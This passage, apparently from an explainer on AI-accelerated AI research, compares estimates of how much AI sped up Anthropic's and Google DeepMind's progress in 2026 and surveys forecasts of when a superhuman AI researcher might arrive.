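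Cotra notes that her estimate of four- to nine-fold is surprisingly close to the 12-fold figure from the staff poll. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because her estimate depends heavily on how much labour contributes to research. If labour counts for a third of research, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, instead of half, it has to rise by the cube of the speed-up, and her range becomes 8- to 27-fold.

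She then says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. For example, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in the past year. If the pace doubles with each further two years' worth of progress, the next two years' worth takes six months, the one after that takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and infinitely many such steps fit into a single year.

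The key assumption is that each gain in capability speeds up researchers by more than enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. We can check this roughly using a threshold calculated by Cunningham and colleagues: each point on the capabilities index has to make research at least 15% more productive. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about the same as one on Epoch's, research would have had to become almost 60 times as productive over the past year, when the index rose 29 points. The figure from the staff poll is 12 times, which is about 9% per point even if AI had been no help a year earlier. The poll was also about people's own work, which is only part of research. On average over the year, then, AI's help was growing too slowly for the acceleration to sustain itself.

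This average probably hides a rising trend, though. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that each recent point must have added more to research than earlier points did. If so, the latest models could be much closer to the threshold than the average for the year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that are easy to run together. He now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than he did, but he has become only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He breaks the feedback loop into three steps:

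| Step | How METR's report changed Davidson's view |
| --- | --- |
| Better AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour produces more research, despite limited chips | Somewhat stronger, but chips could still become a bottleneck |
| More research produces better AI | Slightly stronger |

On the second step, he thinks the doubled pace refutes economists who expected a shortage of computing power to cancel out the benefit of extra labour almost immediately. The doubled pace is still consistent with the view he always found more plausible, that the shortage starts to matter later. Progress could also slow if many new methods work only in ever larger training runs, though he counts METR's finding about bottlenecks as evidence against this.

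Davidson adds that people who doubt AI's role in the speed-up should instead become more confident in the third step, since something must have made research more fruitful. This is right if the improvement lasts. But if Anthropic got a late, one-off boost from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suspects, neither the second step nor the third has to be any stronger from now on. Davidson himself concludes that it "could go either way". He still expects progress to become two to three times faster once AI automates AI research, even without an explosion, and doesn't think society could handle that.

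### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind has used AI just as widely without seeing the same effect. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

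Google's experience suggests that having AI write the code is not enough to double the pace. Anthropic's internal models may have become good enough to help with harder parts of the work, such as choosing and interpreting experiments, or its speed-up may have had another cause. The two companies also use different indexes, so some of the difference could come from how they measure.

In an interview published on 29 November, a month after the report, Google DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems to contradict the report, but he may have been describing newer models than the report covered. Both statements could also be true of the same period, because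 if ideas were getting harder to find, AI's help could have been a major cause of progress while only keeping it from slowing down.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from August, had barely moved the group's dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from 10 November, every forecaster expected a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The group defines this milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI, even if the humans were the best in the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

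Their biggest reason was METR's report. They calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways:

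| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point helps research | July or December 2027 |
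| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume no further speed-up from automation, so a superhuman researcher could arrive in 2027 or 2028 even if progress only continues at its present rate. That makes the forecast more robust than Cotra's extrapolation, which requires the acceleration to compound. The full model includes further automation, which is one reason its date is so early. When the group also required the model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because this implied that AI's help was growing more slowly than in most of the cases they had previously kept.

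The methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent because they rely heavily on data from one company and on METR's interpretation of it. Anthropic's speed-up could be closer to 1.3 than to 2, which would make most of the dates later.

The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This goes well beyond automating AI research. Even if AI became a superhuman researcher in mid-2027, it would have only months to master every other field.

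A panel assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave far later dates for a similar milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report and most of the year's results in mathematics. Top forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. But the panel's question also covered every kind of office and professional work, and in much of that work AI has no quick way to check its answers.
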